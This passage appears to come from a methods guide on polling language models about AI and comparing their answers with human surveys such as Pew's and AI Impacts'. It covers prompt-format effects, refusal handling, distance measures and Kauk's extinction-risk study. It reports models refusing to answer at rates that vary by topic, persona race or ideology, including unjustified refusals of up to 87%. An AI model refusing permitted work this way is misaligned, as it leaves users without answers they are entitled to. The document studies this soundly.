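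More reasoning often reduces the effects of format, but it doesn't reliably remove them. In Huang's tests, reasoning moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the yes-or-no test 0.70 closer to zero. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the maximum reasoning setting nearly eliminated the effect of option position, but the words "yes" and "no" still influenced the answers. GPT-5.6-Luna's tendency to affirm the question fell from 0.42 to 0.22, while its score on the ordinary yes-or-no test barely changed.

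A model may also skip reasoning even when researchers request it. At the low reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 5 used none in 99.1% of its replies. Researchers should therefore record how much reasoning a model used as well as the level they requested.

### Testing every combination

Changing one detail at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination, such as when option order affects answers with lettered options but not with numbered ones. A *crossed design* tests every combination. For the made-up statement about good and harm, a researcher could use four wordings, the original and reversed directions, and two option orders. This gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 prompts, and running each 100 times would produce 1,600 answers. *QSTN* (2025) describes software that can automate much of this, including changes to wording, labels and the order of questions and options.

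Suppose the overall share of optimistic answers is 55%, after counting disagreement with the reversed statements as optimism. The researcher can then average the results for each wording, direction and order:

| What changes | Average share of optimistic answers | Variance, in squared points | Share of the three variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the statement | 70%, 40% | 225 | 90% |
| Wording | 61%, 57%, 53%, 49% | 20 | 8% |
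| Option order | 57%, 53% | 4 | 2% |

The variance is the average squared distance from 55%. For direction, both figures are 15 points away, so the variance is 15² = 225. If the three effects add together, they explain all the differences among the 16 prompts apart from chance. Any larger differences come from interactions between the effects. With 100 runs per prompt, each prompt's share has a standard error of nearly five points, so a small leftover difference may be due to chance rather than an interaction.

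In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) used a larger crossed design to compare the effect of the prompt with the effect they wanted to measure. They gave two personality questionnaires to 13 small, openly available models, using five personas and five equivalent versions each of the persona description, the instruction, the item and the option symbols, for a total of 3,125 prompts per item. For a given persona, two equivalent prompts typically produced answers half a point to a full point apart on a five-point scale.

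In most of these models, the instruction and the option symbols mattered more than paraphrases of the item or persona. On some items, even the largest models' answers varied more with the choice of prompt than with the choice of persona. The researchers read the answers from token probabilities, switched off reasoning and did not vary option order, so their figures may not apply to the leading chatbots. Their method would also work with repeated answers from those chatbots.

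### When a result is too unstable to report

In the made-up design, direction has by far the largest effect, but it is also the easiest to deal with because the two versions balance each other. Wording is harder to deal with because the four wordings are only a few of the many reasonable ways to ask the question, and another four might have given a different average.

The usual formula for 1,600 independent answers covers only chance variation between runs of these particular prompts. It gives a margin of error below 2.5 points, which makes 55% appear clearly above half. To account for the choice of wording, the researcher should treat the four wording averages as the sample. Their standard deviation is 5.2 points, so the 95% margin is 3.18 × 5.2/√4, or about eight points. (The multiplier is 3.18 instead of the usual 1.96 because there are only four averages.) The plausible range is therefore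 47% to 63%, and the model may not lean toward optimism.

This range would narrow with more wordings but barely with more runs. With ten wordings that varied as much, the margin would be just under four points. Comparisons between two models or two versions of a question have the same problem. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) proposes a statistical test designed to give stable results across equivalent prompts.

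A reasonable rule is to call a model more optimistic than the public only if the whole range across wordings is above the public's figure. If the range includes that figure, the researcher should publish the range and say that the direction of the gap is uncertain. The researcher should fix the wordings and this rule, like the other settings, before the first run.

Even a stable average may not describe the answer to any particular prompt. The model in the example has a balanced score of 55%, but it agrees 70% of the time when someone suggests that AI will do more good than harm. Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims about a model's opinions to the setting in which they were tested. For the example model, that would mean publishing the 70% and 60% figures with their exact wordings, along with the 55%.

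## Refusals, neutral answers and "not sure"

In the made-up experiment on good and harm, the model agreed or disagreed in every run, but real models sometimes do neither. If 40 of 100 replies contain no choice, the researcher has to decide how to treat them before calculating any share, and that decision can determine whether the model falls above or below a baseline.

Pew's item on AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years is a good example, because it separates a mixed opinion from no opinion. The options run from "very positive" to "very negative", with "equally positive and negative" in the middle. Below them, after a blank line, Pew adds "Not sure". A model might reply in any of these ways:

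| Kind of reply | Made-up example | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Outright refusal | "I don't take positions on this." | Refusal |
| Disclaimer, then an answer | "I have no personal views, but somewhat positive." | Somewhat positive, with a note of the disclaimer |
| Balanced essay | Two paragraphs on benefits and two on harms, with no verdict | Refusal, counted separately |
| Middle option | "Equally positive and negative." | Equally positive and negative |
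| "Not sure" | "Not sure." | Not sure |
| Technical failure | An error message, or a reply cut off before the answer | Failed run |

A *refusal* is a reply in which the model declines to choose any of the substantive options, which here are the five from "very positive" to "very negative". "Not sure" is a separate category when the poll offers it, because human respondents could choose it too.

A balanced essay, which lists arguments on both sides, is the easiest reply to misclassify. A coder who records it as "equally positive and negative" treats a list of arguments as a judgement that the good and the harm will balance. Combining categories can also misclassify replies. In their study of the 2024 election, Cen and colleagues asked models which presidential candidate was the most trustworthy, the most divisive and so on, and had another model score how well each reply matched each candidate,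 "Other" or "Unsure". They used the combined share of "Other" and "Unsure" as a proxy for refusals, and it exceeded 40% for every trait. A reply that named some other politician would have raised that share, even though it answered the question.

Even technical failures can depend on the subject. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) tests whether models give the same facts to people from different backgrounds. Of 37,500 queries, 95 still ended in errors after up to five retries. Two Mistral models produced 67 of those errors, all on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The researchers suspect deliberate avoidance but haven't confirmed it. Anyone who discards failed runs should first check whether they cluster on particular items.

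### Why models decline to choose

Developers train models to handle disputed subjects in particular ways, and some publish their rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules in an earlier edition. Three of them concern opinions: the model should assume an objective point of view, present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum, and treat no topic as off limits unless a safety rule applies. A model that followed these rules would discuss AI regulation at length without giving its own opinion, rather than refuse to answer.

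OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that objectivity is a default that users can override only with explicit instructions. "Choose exactly one option" could be such an instruction. A model could therefore be following the rules both when it answers the question alone with a balanced essay and when it picks "somewhat positive" after being told to choose.

OpenAI also tests ChatGPT for political bias. According to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, the company checks whether ChatGPT acts as if it had political opinions and whether it covers contested topics one-sidedly. Training a model to do well on this test would probably make its answers to political poll questions more neutral.

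It is less clear how the three rules would apply to poll questions about AI. They name no subjects, so it is unclear from their wording whether AI policy counts as contested. A model might treat "should the government restrict AI?" as a political dispute and "will AI reduce the number of jobs?" as a request for a forecast, which it can give. OpenAI also has a stake in the first question. One of the three goals in the Model Spec is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm, and neutral answers about AI regulation might help with that. But OpenAI says these goals are not direct instructions to the model, so a neutral answer is not evidence that the model is protecting the company.

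The rules are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow them. In its own tests, overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover the whole document, so compliance with the rule on objectivity could be higher or lower.

Other refusals have little to do with neutrality. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had models answer a survey about abortion while playing different personas. Only Llama-3.1-8B refused, and it gave three kinds of reasons: it could not promote or condone abortion, some answer options were stigmatising, or the request involved a minor. Rewording the options might have prevented the second kind of refusal, and changing the persona's age might have prevented the third. A model may also decline Pew's item on excitement and concern because the question asks how AI "makes you feel".

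### How refusal rates vary

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) compares models on 38 topics, with three user personas for each. When the user asked directly for an opinion, Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8% of conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 8.8% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 7.9%. When the user argued for a position instead, no model refused more than about 1% of the time. Poll questions also ask directly for an opinion, so they may produce many more refusals than an argument about the same subject would.

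The refusal rate also depended on how refusals were counted. Llama 4 Maverick refused all three personas on only three of the 38 topics (7.9%), and no other model did so on any topic. A researcher could therefore report a refusal rate of about 30% or 8% for Llama 4 Maverick from the same conversations.

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, classified more than 11,000 replies from eight models to questions about their own treatment, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol always gave a usable answer. Claude Opus 4.8 gave one in 63.3% of its replies and refused in 18.4%, and most of the rest were in the wrong format. Hermes, which Nous Research built on Llama 3.1, refused in only 1.3% of its replies but gave usable answers in just 37.1%. Most of its unusable replies were malformed, and about a third of all its replies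 reached the length limit. If Hung had counted every unusable reply as a refusal, Hermes would have had the highest refusal rate of the eight models.

The models also gave usable answers less often when asked how much of one outcome they would trade for another (71.9%) than when the question graded intensity in words (92.3%). Every trade-off that Hung could score for Claude was exactly zero, so even these usable answers contained no information. Hung's main analysis required a complete set of scores, so it left out Claude, Hermes and Llama, and its conclusions apply only to the five models that answered most readily.

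A model can refuse some controversial topics much more often than others. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), the Llama models' refusals were concentrated on Gaza, Indigenous rights, abortion and Ukraine. The models rarely refused questions about climate or gun control, which also divide Americans. Refusal rates also varied with the user's stated ideology. Llama 4 Scout refused 13.5% of requests from one ideological group and 3.1% from another, and Llama 3.1 8B refused 64.9% of requests about Gaza from users described as conservative.

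Refusals can also change the make-up of a simulated sample. In the abortion survey, Llama-3.1-8B refused for 8% to 10% of the 627 personas in each of three rounds. It refused at least once for 8.1% of White personas and 75.0% of those whose race was given as "Other". Dropping all of these personas would remove most of the "Other" group but leave the overall sample nearly as large. Refusal rates also depend on the task. Using persona prompts, *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found unjustified refusal rates of 0% to 87% across models when they judged whether text was offensive, and 0% to 13% when they judged whether one sentence followed from another.

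These figures don't show whether models refuse questions about AI more often than questions about other subjects. Hung's study comes closest, but a model could decline to say whether it minds being shut down and still readily predict how AI will affect employment. The models Kauk tested gave valid answers to nearly all his questions about an AI catastrophe, but he asked for a number in a fixed format. A direct test would be to ask the same models matched questions in the same format, such as whether AI will lead to fewer jobs and whether foreign trade will.

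### "Don't know" in human surveys

Pollsters have to classify non-answers too. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152 August 2024 Final Questionnaire* (2024) tells telephone interviewers not to read "don't know" or "refused" aloud, so people have to volunteer these answers. Pew combines them with questions left blank online, so its "no answer" figure can include people who had no opinion, wouldn't share theirs or skipped the question.

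Pew offers "Not sure" as an answer to questions about AI's effect on the country, its effect on jobs, and whether government regulation will go too far or not far enough, but not to the question about excitement and concern. Yam told 80,000 Hours that the percentage who choose "Not sure" reaches the high teens or low 20s on some questions. In February 2026, 13% of respondents weren't sure how AI would affect society, while only 1% gave no answer to the June question about excitement and concern. Some people who are unsure how they feel about AI probably choose "equally concerned and excited" because it commits them to the least.

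A researcher should offer the model "Not sure" when, and only when, Pew offered it. If she adds it to the excitement item, the model can avoid a choice that Pew's respondents had to make or skip. Where Pew did offer it, she can compare the model's "not sure" answers directly with the public's. A model that refuses in 40% of runs has no close counterpart in a survey where 1% of people gave no answer, and that difference is worth reporting.

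### Ways to treat the refusals in 100 runs

Suppose a researcher asks a model Pew's question about AI's effect on the country 100 times. She gets 45 positive answers, 15 negative answers and 40 refusals, and the model never chooses "equally" or "not sure". In Pew's 2024 surveys, 17% of the public and 56% of experts gave a positive answer.

| Treatment | Model's positive share | Compared with the public | Compared with the experts |
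|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the refusals | 45/60 = 75% | 58 points above | 19 points above |
| Count refusals as a category | 45/100 = 45% | 28 points above | 11 points below |
| Report bounds | 45% to 85% | 28 to 68 points above | 11 points below to 29 above |

The model is more positive than the public on every treatment. Its position relative to the experts is undetermined.

A researcher who drops the refusals assumes that those runs would have split like the others, with 30 of the 40 positive. The assumption is riskier when they average several items, because a model may answer some and refuse others. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) reports that Claude 3 Haiku refused to predict how favourably voters would see Kamala Harris but made a prediction for Donald Trump. An average over the remaining answers would describe only the questions that the model answered.

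Dropping refusals can also make the comparison with people unfair. Pew's percentages are shares of all respondents, including those who chose "equally" or "not sure", while the model's 75% covers only runs in which it took a side. On Pew's similar question about society in February 2026, 16% of the public were positive and 40% negative, so 29% of those who took a side were positive. If about a quarter of the experts had taken no side in 2024, the same calculation would raise their positive share from 56% to 75%, equal to the model's.

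Counting refusals as a separate category avoids guessing what the model would otherwise have said. The result, 45% positive, 15% negative and 40% refusals, best describes what users who asked this exact question would get. It misleads only if someone reports the 45% alone, because readers may assume the other 55% were negative.

The lower bound of 45% assumes that none of the refusals would have been positive answers, and the upper bound of (45 + 40)/100 = 85% assumes that all of them would have been. The distance between the bounds always equals the refusal rate, so a model that refused in 5% of runs would have bounds only five points apart. The conclusion would change if 11 of the 40 refusals, or 27.5%, would have been positive, because the model would then match the experts.

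Chance variation between runs widens the range further. The 95% margin is about ten points at the lower bound and seven at the upper, which gives a range of roughly 35% to 92%. If the researcher drops the refusals instead, she gets 75% with a margin of 11 points, or 64% to 86%. That whole range is above the experts' 56%, but the result looks conclusive only because the margin excludes uncertainty about the refusals. More runs would shrink the margins, but the bounds would move closer together only if the refusal rate fell.

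Bounds assume, however, that each refusal replaces an answer the model would otherwise have given. This is reasonable for a person who keeps an opinion private, but a model's refusal may be a trained response with no particular answer behind it. In that case, the bounds show only how much the results could change depending on how refusals are counted.

The researcher could instead tell the model to choose an option, assuming that the forced answer is the one it had withheld. But forcing a choice can change the answer, so she should report the forced result separately, with the original refusal rate. Another way to avoid refusals is to ask for an essay. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, had 27 models write short essays on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rate each essay's position. They say that this produces fewer refusals than direct questions.

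They also asked the models to write from eight extreme political positions, and measured how much of the political map each model's essays covered. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 were both near the centre by default, but GPT-4's essays covered 45% of the map and DeepSeek-V2's covered less than 6%. Models with equally neutral default answers can therefore differ greatly in what they will argue on request, although narrow coverage could reflect a lack of ability as well as a trained limit.

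Finally, the researcher could read the probabilities of the answer letters, but rescaling them to add up to 100% can have the same effect as dropping the refusals. Suppose the model gives a 96% probability to words that begin a refusal, 3% to the letters of the positive options and 1% to those of the negative ones. The rescaled result is 75% positive, the same figure as before, but it is based on only 4% of the model's probability. Readers can see this only if the researcher also reports the letters' total probability before rescaling.

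## Calculating the distance between model and human answers

Once a researcher has dealt with the refusals, she has two sets of percentages to compare. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 figures, 9% of the public are more excited than concerned, 37% are equally concerned and excited, and 52% are more concerned than excited. Dividing each share by their total of 98% removes the non-answers and gives 9.2%, 37.8% and 53.1%.

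Suppose Model A gives these answers 8%, 90% and 2% of the time, and Model B always answers "more concerned than excited". The choice of distance measure determines which model's answers are closer to the public's.

### Net shares and means

The simplest measure is the *net share*, the percentage of "more excited" answers minus the percentage of "more concerned" answers. For the public it is 9.2 − 53.1 = −43.9. For Model A it is 8 − 2 = +6, and for Model B it is −100. Subtracting the public's figure from each model's gives gaps of +49.9 and −56.1 points. These gaps are *signed*, so a positive gap means the model's answers are more favourable to AI than the public's, and a negative gap means they are less favourable.

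A difference in means gives the same result here. If "excited" counts as 1, "equally" as 0 and "concerned" as −1, the average answer is the net share divided by 100. On a longer scale, such as one from "very positive" to "very negative", the mean also reflects how strong each answer is, but it assumes that every step on the scale is the same size.

Both measures can miss large differences. A country where 28% were excited, 72% were concerned and nobody chose "equally" would have a net share of −44, almost the same as the American public's.

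### Distances between whole distributions

*Total variation distance* is the smallest share of answers that would have to change to make two distributions identical. With p_i for the public's share on option i and q_i for the model's, the formula is

TV = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

Model A differs from the public by 1.2, 52.2 and 51.1 points on the three options. Half the total is about 52 points, which gives a distance of 0.52. Model B's distance is 0.47, so it is closer to the public.

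Other measures come from information theory. *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, Σ p_i log₂(p_i/q_i), is large when the model rarely chooses options that people often choose, and infinite for Model B, which never chooses "excited" or "equally". The divergence also changes if the researcher swaps the two distributions, and *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) warns that this could change the conclusion about a model.

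*Jensen-Shannon divergence* avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, m_i = (p_i + q_i)/2:

JSD = ½ Σ p_i log₂(p_i/m_i) + ½ Σ q_i log₂(q_i/m_i)

Terms with a share of zero count as zero. The result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common. Model A scores 0.293 and Model B 0.287, so they are nearly tied. Some studies instead use the square root, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, which would be 0.54 for both models, so a reader has to check which version a study reports.

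None of these three measures accounts for the order of the answer options. Santurkar and colleagues give an example in which everyone in a survey answers "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" would have the same total variation distance from the public as one that always answers "not at all", although "a fair amount" is much closer in meaning to "a great deal".

*Wasserstein distance* measures both how many answers have to move and how far. To turn Model A's answers into the public's, the researcher would move 51.1 points from "equally" to "concerned" and 1.2 points from "equally" to "excited". Each move is one step, so the total is 52.2 points after rounding, or 0.522. For Model B, she would move 37.8 points one step and 9.2 points two steps, for a total of 56.1 points after rounding, or 0.561.

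For ordered options one step apart, the researcher can get the same result from cumulative shares, as in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026). P_i is the share of the public that chose option i or any option before it, and Q_i is the same share for the model:

W = Σ |P_i − Q_i|, for i from 1 to N − 1

The public's cumulative shares are 9.2% after "excited" and 46.9% after "equally", and Model A's are 8% and 98%. The differences are 1.2 and 51.1 points, which again add up to 52.2, allowing for rounding.

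Wasserstein distance makes sense only if the options have an order. "Not sure" has no natural place between "more jobs" and "fewer jobs", so a researcher should either leave it out of the calculation and report it separately, or use a measure that ignores order. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the Wasserstein distance with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores order. The average is harder to interpret than either distance alone because it doesn't correspond to a number of answers or of steps along the scale.

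### OpinionQA's score

Santurkar and colleagues, who read the models' answers from token probabilities, turned Wasserstein distance into a score between 0 and 1. The largest possible distance on N ordered options is N − 1 steps, so they divide by that number, subtract the result from 1, and average over all K items:

Score = (1/K) Σ [1 − W/(N − 1)]

For Pew's item, N is 3. Model A scores 1 − 0.522/2 = 0.74, and Model B scores 1 − 0.561/2 = 0.72.

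This calculation requires "equally" to be in the middle, although Pew lists it last. For such cases, Santurkar and colleagues number options like "very good", "very bad" and "neither good nor bad" as 1, 2 and 1.5. But the largest distance on that scale is 1, so dividing by N − 1 = 2 would mean that no model could score below 0.5. Numbering the options 1, 3 and 2 still puts the last one in the middle, and makes the largest distance 2, so the division is correct.

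The next table adds a model that chooses at random and the public's own answers from December 2022, again without non-answers.

| Compared with the public of June 2026 | Excited, equally, concerned | Gap in net share | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon divergence | OpinionQA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8%, 90%, 2% | +50 points | 0.52 | 0.293 | 0.74 |
| Model B | 0%, 0%, 100% | −56 points | 0.47 | 0.287 | 0.72 |
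| Random choice | 33% each | +44 points | 0.24 | 0.070 | 0.78 |
| Public, December 2022 | 15%, 46%, 38% | +21 points | 0.15 | 0.017 | 0.90 |

The score doesn't show whether a model is more or less concerned than the public. Models A and B have almost the same score, but Model A is far less concerned than the public and Model B far more. The score also doesn't measure agreement with the majority. Just over half of the public chose "more concerned", which Model A almost never chooses and Model B always does, yet Model A scores slightly higher. A model that picked answers at random would score higher than both.

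Santurkar and colleagues separately tested for agreement with the most common human answer. They sharpened each human distribution until nearly everyone chose the most popular option, then recalculated the score. Against a public distribution sharpened this way, Model B would score 1.00 and Model A 0.47.

### When measures disagree

Published results also depend on the distance measure. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models. It compared average answers using the mean squared difference on a scale from 0 to 1, and whole distributions using Kullback-Leibler divergence. Across models, countries and languages, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.47.

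To judge whether a distance was large, he also calculated the distances between different countries' answers. The mean squared difference between one version of Llama 3 and Americans was 0.059, less than the 0.069 between Germans and Iranians. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the same model and Americans was 1.47, more than three times the 0.44 between Germans and Iranians. A researcher who used only the first measure could have concluded that the model's answers were humanlike.

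*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), a study of security surveys, had models write out the distribution of answers they expected from people. The models looked similar to one another on Jensen-Shannon divergence, but most agreed poorly with the human answers on a score based on chi-square distance. Chi-square measures usually divide each squared difference by the expected share, so an error on an option that few people choose can dominate the result.

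These studies didn't cover attitudes toward AI, but the arithmetic is the same for any subject. Researchers should choose the distance measure and the prompt settings before seeing the answers, and publish the response percentages so that readers can calculate other measures.

### Direction, benefits and risks

A researcher needs a signed measure, such as the gap in net share, to tell whether a model is more optimistic about AI than the public. She must first decide which answer to each item is favourable to AI. This is easy for "more excited than concerned" but not for "the government should regulate AI more strictly", because an AI enthusiast might support stricter regulation to win public trust. Items on regulation therefore need a separate scale.

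Benefits and risks also need separate scales. One person can expect AI both to cure diseases and to cause disasters, while another expects it to do neither. On a single scale from unfavourable to favourable, both could land in the middle. Suppose a model is 30 points more likely than the public to expect major medical benefits and 30 points more likely to expect serious accidents. On a single scale, these gaps would be +30 and −30, which average to zero. The model would appear to agree perfectly with the public, although it differs by 30 points on each item.

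Averaging absolute gaps prevents this cancellation but loses their direction, so a researcher can report both averages. In this example, the average signed gap is 0 and the average absolute gap is 30 points, which together show that large gaps are cancelling out. Separate averages for benefits and risks would show that the model is 30 points more positive about benefits and 30 points more worried about risks. Even these averages depend on the mix of questions. If a survey has eight questions about jobs and one about medicine, its average will mostly reflect answers about jobs.

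An average over groups of people can hide changes in the same way. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) trained Bielik, a Polish model, to answer questions about values more like the five groups it had imitated worst. Its distance from the human answers fell by 16.8%, but the group it imitated worst changed from older Americans to older Chinese people. The researchers concluded that the training had redistributed the errors rather than removed them.

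### Spread as well as centre

A model's answers can have the same average as the public's but vary much less. The standard deviation measures this variation as the typical distance from the average. With the answers coded 1, 0 and −1, the standard deviation is 0.66 for the public, 0.31 for Model A and 0 for Model B.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, measured the centre, the spread and the overall distance separately. They had GPT-4o-mini answer 84 questions from a large survey of American political opinion as a member of each of 20 demographic groups. They asked each question 20 times per group, and often all 20 answers were identical. When asked once for a group's whole distribution instead, the model slightly overstated the spread, while the repeated answers understated it by about ten times as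 much. The repeated answers matched better only in some cases where the group was nearly unanimous.

A model that always gives the same answer can't match a divided public. Its Wasserstein distance is the average number of steps between its answer and each respondent's. On Pew's item, the best score such a model can get is 0.72, by always choosing "more concerned." Always choosing "equally" gives 0.69, and always choosing "excited" gives 0.28.

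Individual people have the same limit. If Pew scored each respondent as a model with one fixed answer, the average American would get only 0.67. The score rewards variety, and one person gives only one answer to a question, so Model A's 0.74 doesn't show that it represents Americans better than an American does. For a chatbot's default answer, it is often more useful to report what the answer is and what share of the public agrees with it.

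The way a researcher draws answers from a model can also change how much they vary. Libovický tested a small Mistral model that reasoned before answering. Its mean squared difference from Americans was 0.188 when he always took the most likely output and 0.022 when he sampled outputs at random. Comparing averages alone would have missed that Kauk's models gave a much narrower range of estimates of AI risk than researchers did.

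### The noise floor

Two random samples of the same public will differ slightly, so researchers should not expect any model to score exactly 1. They can estimate this *noise floor* by splitting the respondents into two random halves, measuring the distance between their answers, and repeating this many times.

In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Jamie Cummins split 85 people's answers to a questionnaire about whether the world is just in half 2,000 times. The average Wasserstein distance between the halves was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 95% of the splits fell between 0.02 and 0.09. Across 251 ways of simulating these people with language models, the average distance from the human answers was 0.19, but the central 95% ranged from 0.04 to 0.36. Some simulations were therefore as close to the human answers as the two halves were to each other.

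Pew's sample is much larger, so its noise floor is lower. Two random halves of the June 2026 sample would typically differ by about 0.01 after dividing by N − 1, for a score of 0.99. Model A's distance of 0.26 is more than 20 times as large, so sampling can't explain it. But this multiple doesn't measure how important the difference is, because a larger survey would lower the noise floor and raise the multiple without any change in the model. A comparison with changes in public opinion is more useful for judging importance. The public's answers in December 2022 are 0.10 from its answers in June 2026, so Model A is about two and a half times as far from the June 2026 public as the December 2022 public is.

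*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) estimates the floor, or best attainable distance, by bootstrapping. It draws new samples of the same size from the original answers, allowing repeats, and measures their distance from the full set. This should give about half the split-half figure, because each half contains fewer people and both halves have sampling error. The paper also calculates the distance for a uniform guess. In its example, the floor is 0.1 and the guess is at 0.2, so a model at 0.15 would be only halfway from guessing to the floor.

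The floor must also account for the limited number of model runs. Even a model whose long-run answers matched the public's exactly would score only about 0.97 on average over 100 runs, because chance differences always add to an unsigned distance. To get a fair benchmark, the researcher could repeatedly draw 100 random respondents and compare their answers with those of the remaining respondents. Smaller groups need their own floors. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) gives a human baseline for each demographic group.

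For a signed gap, the researcher can combine both kinds of error in one interval. If n people answered the survey and the model answered r times, the standard error of the gap is

SE = √(s_public²/n + s_model²/r)

where each s is the standard deviation of the coded answers. For the public, the first term alone gives about 1.2 points after a small increase for Pew's weights. For Model A with 100 runs, the second gives 0.31/√100, or 3.1 points. Together they give 3.3 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 6.5. The gap of 50 points therefore has a 95% interval of about 43 to 56. With 1,000 runs, the margin would fall to about three points, and more runs would then help little because most of the remaining error comes from the survey.

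For other measures, she can bootstrap by redrawing both the survey respondents and the model's runs, recalculating the distance, and repeating this thousands of times. Redrawing only the respondents would treat the model's percentages as exact. If she used several wordings, she should redraw those as well.

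## Two studies that put AI survey questions to models

Two studies from 2026 asked language models survey questions about AI and compared the answers with large human surveys. Kauk collected the models' default answers by asking them to forecast the risk of extinction without assigning them an identity. In *Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2026) told models to answer as schoolteachers. Because only the second study assigned a persona, a gap between model and human answers means something different in each.

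### How Kauk asked about extinction

Kauk copied the extinction question word for word from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. His prompt also asked each model for a range it was 90% confident contained the probability, the most likely cause of such an outcome, and a justification of up to 150 words. The model had to choose the cause from four options: malicious use, competitive pressure between companies or armed forces ("AI race"), failures inside organisations, and loss of control over AI ("rogue AI").

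He found his models in the catalogue of OpenRouter, a platform that gives customers access to models from many developers. After removing duplicates, he read 344 descriptions and kept 249 general-purpose models. He left out models built for narrower tasks such as coding, role-play or image generation, and five that answer through live web search.

Kauk queried every model five times at each of its reasoning settings, from none to maximum. The 3,330 calls cost about $35, and 96.7% returned a valid answer. Of the 110 failures, 70 were technical. Even if the other 40 were all refusals, the refusal rate was about 1%. Six models never gave a valid answer, and Kauk could not assign the developers of two others to a region, which left 241 models.

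| | 241 models, November 2026 | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

For this comparison, Kauk gave each model one value, usually the average of its five runs at the default reasoning setting.

### Above the researchers or below them

The models' median estimate of the risk was five points higher than the researchers', but the models' mean was six points lower. A minority of researchers gave very high answers, which raised the researchers' mean. Hardly any models gave such answers, so their mean and median were nearly the same.

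A headline could truthfully report either that models give a higher chance of extinction than the median AI researcher or that they give a lower chance than the researchers' mean. The median seems more useful for comparing a chatbot's answer with an ordinary researcher's. An answer of 10% from a chatbot, for example, is higher than the answers of at least half the researchers. The mean is more useful for pooling the researchers' forecasts into one number, because it gives full weight to answers of 50% or 70%.

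The result also depends on the survey year. In the December 2024 wave of the AI Impacts survey, the researchers' median was 10% and their mean was 18.3%. With those figures, the gap in medians disappears and the gap in means grows to about eight points. A different group of experts could change the result even more. Kauk cites a forecasting tournament in which subject specialists' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk from AI differed by roughly a factor of ten (superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events).

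The difference in spread is much clearer, though Kauk's method exaggerates it a little. Each researcher answered once, while most models' values are averages of five runs, which vary less than single answers. His reliability figure for a single run, 0.54, allows a rough correction. It implies that 0.46 of the variance of single answers is due to chance. Averaging five runs divides that part by five, so the averages have 0.54 + 0.46/5 = 0.63 of the variance of single answers. The standard deviation of the models' single answers would then be about 4.6/√0.63, or 5.8 points, and the researchers' 23.0 points is still about four times as large.

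Kauk warns that models may give people the impression of a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among humans. Someone who asked five chatbots would probably get five answers near 10%, and might take this for agreement among independent sources. But five researchers picked at random could easily include one who says 0% and another who says 40%.

### What changes the stated risk

Kauk fitted a statistical model that estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant, and reports the effects as *odds ratios*. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. An odds ratio of 1.29 raises those odds to 0.143, or a probability of 12.5%. The data are compatible with no effect if the odds ratio's 95% interval includes 1.

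| Comparison | Odds ratio for the best estimate (95% interval) | Odds ratio for the upper bound (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Price ten times higher | 1.29 (1.16–1.43) | 1.49 (1.35–1.65) |
| Release one year later | 1.06 (0.92–1.22) | 1.21 (1.05–1.38) |
| Chinese developer instead of American | 1.25 (1.03–1.52) | 1.38 (1.14–1.69) |
| Maximum reasoning instead of medium | 1.07 (0.99–1.15) | 1.14 (1.05–1.23) |

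The upper bound moved more than the best estimate in every row. Asking only for a single number would have revealed an effect of price, a doubtful effect of region, and no other effects.

Price had the clearest effect. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at an input price of $0.03 per million tokens to 13.2% at $16. Kauk uses price as a stand-in for capability, since better models usually cost more. His statistical model accounts for lasting differences between developers, so the result is less likely to come only from a few developers whose models are expensive and give higher estimates. But the price result can't explain why a more capable model would give a higher risk estimate. Such a model might assess AI's abilities more accurately, or it might have retained more of what people have written about the danger.

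Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones did, but they did not give higher risk estimates. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points among those released on or after that date. Kauk considers whether newer models have begun to base their answers partly on knowledge of their own abilities, and cites experiments in which models predicted fairly well which questions they would get right. He says his data do not show this. Models would also converge if they learned from the same texts or if their developers used similar post-training methods. He suggests a much better test, which is to withhold published risk estimates from a model's training text and check whether its answer stays the same.

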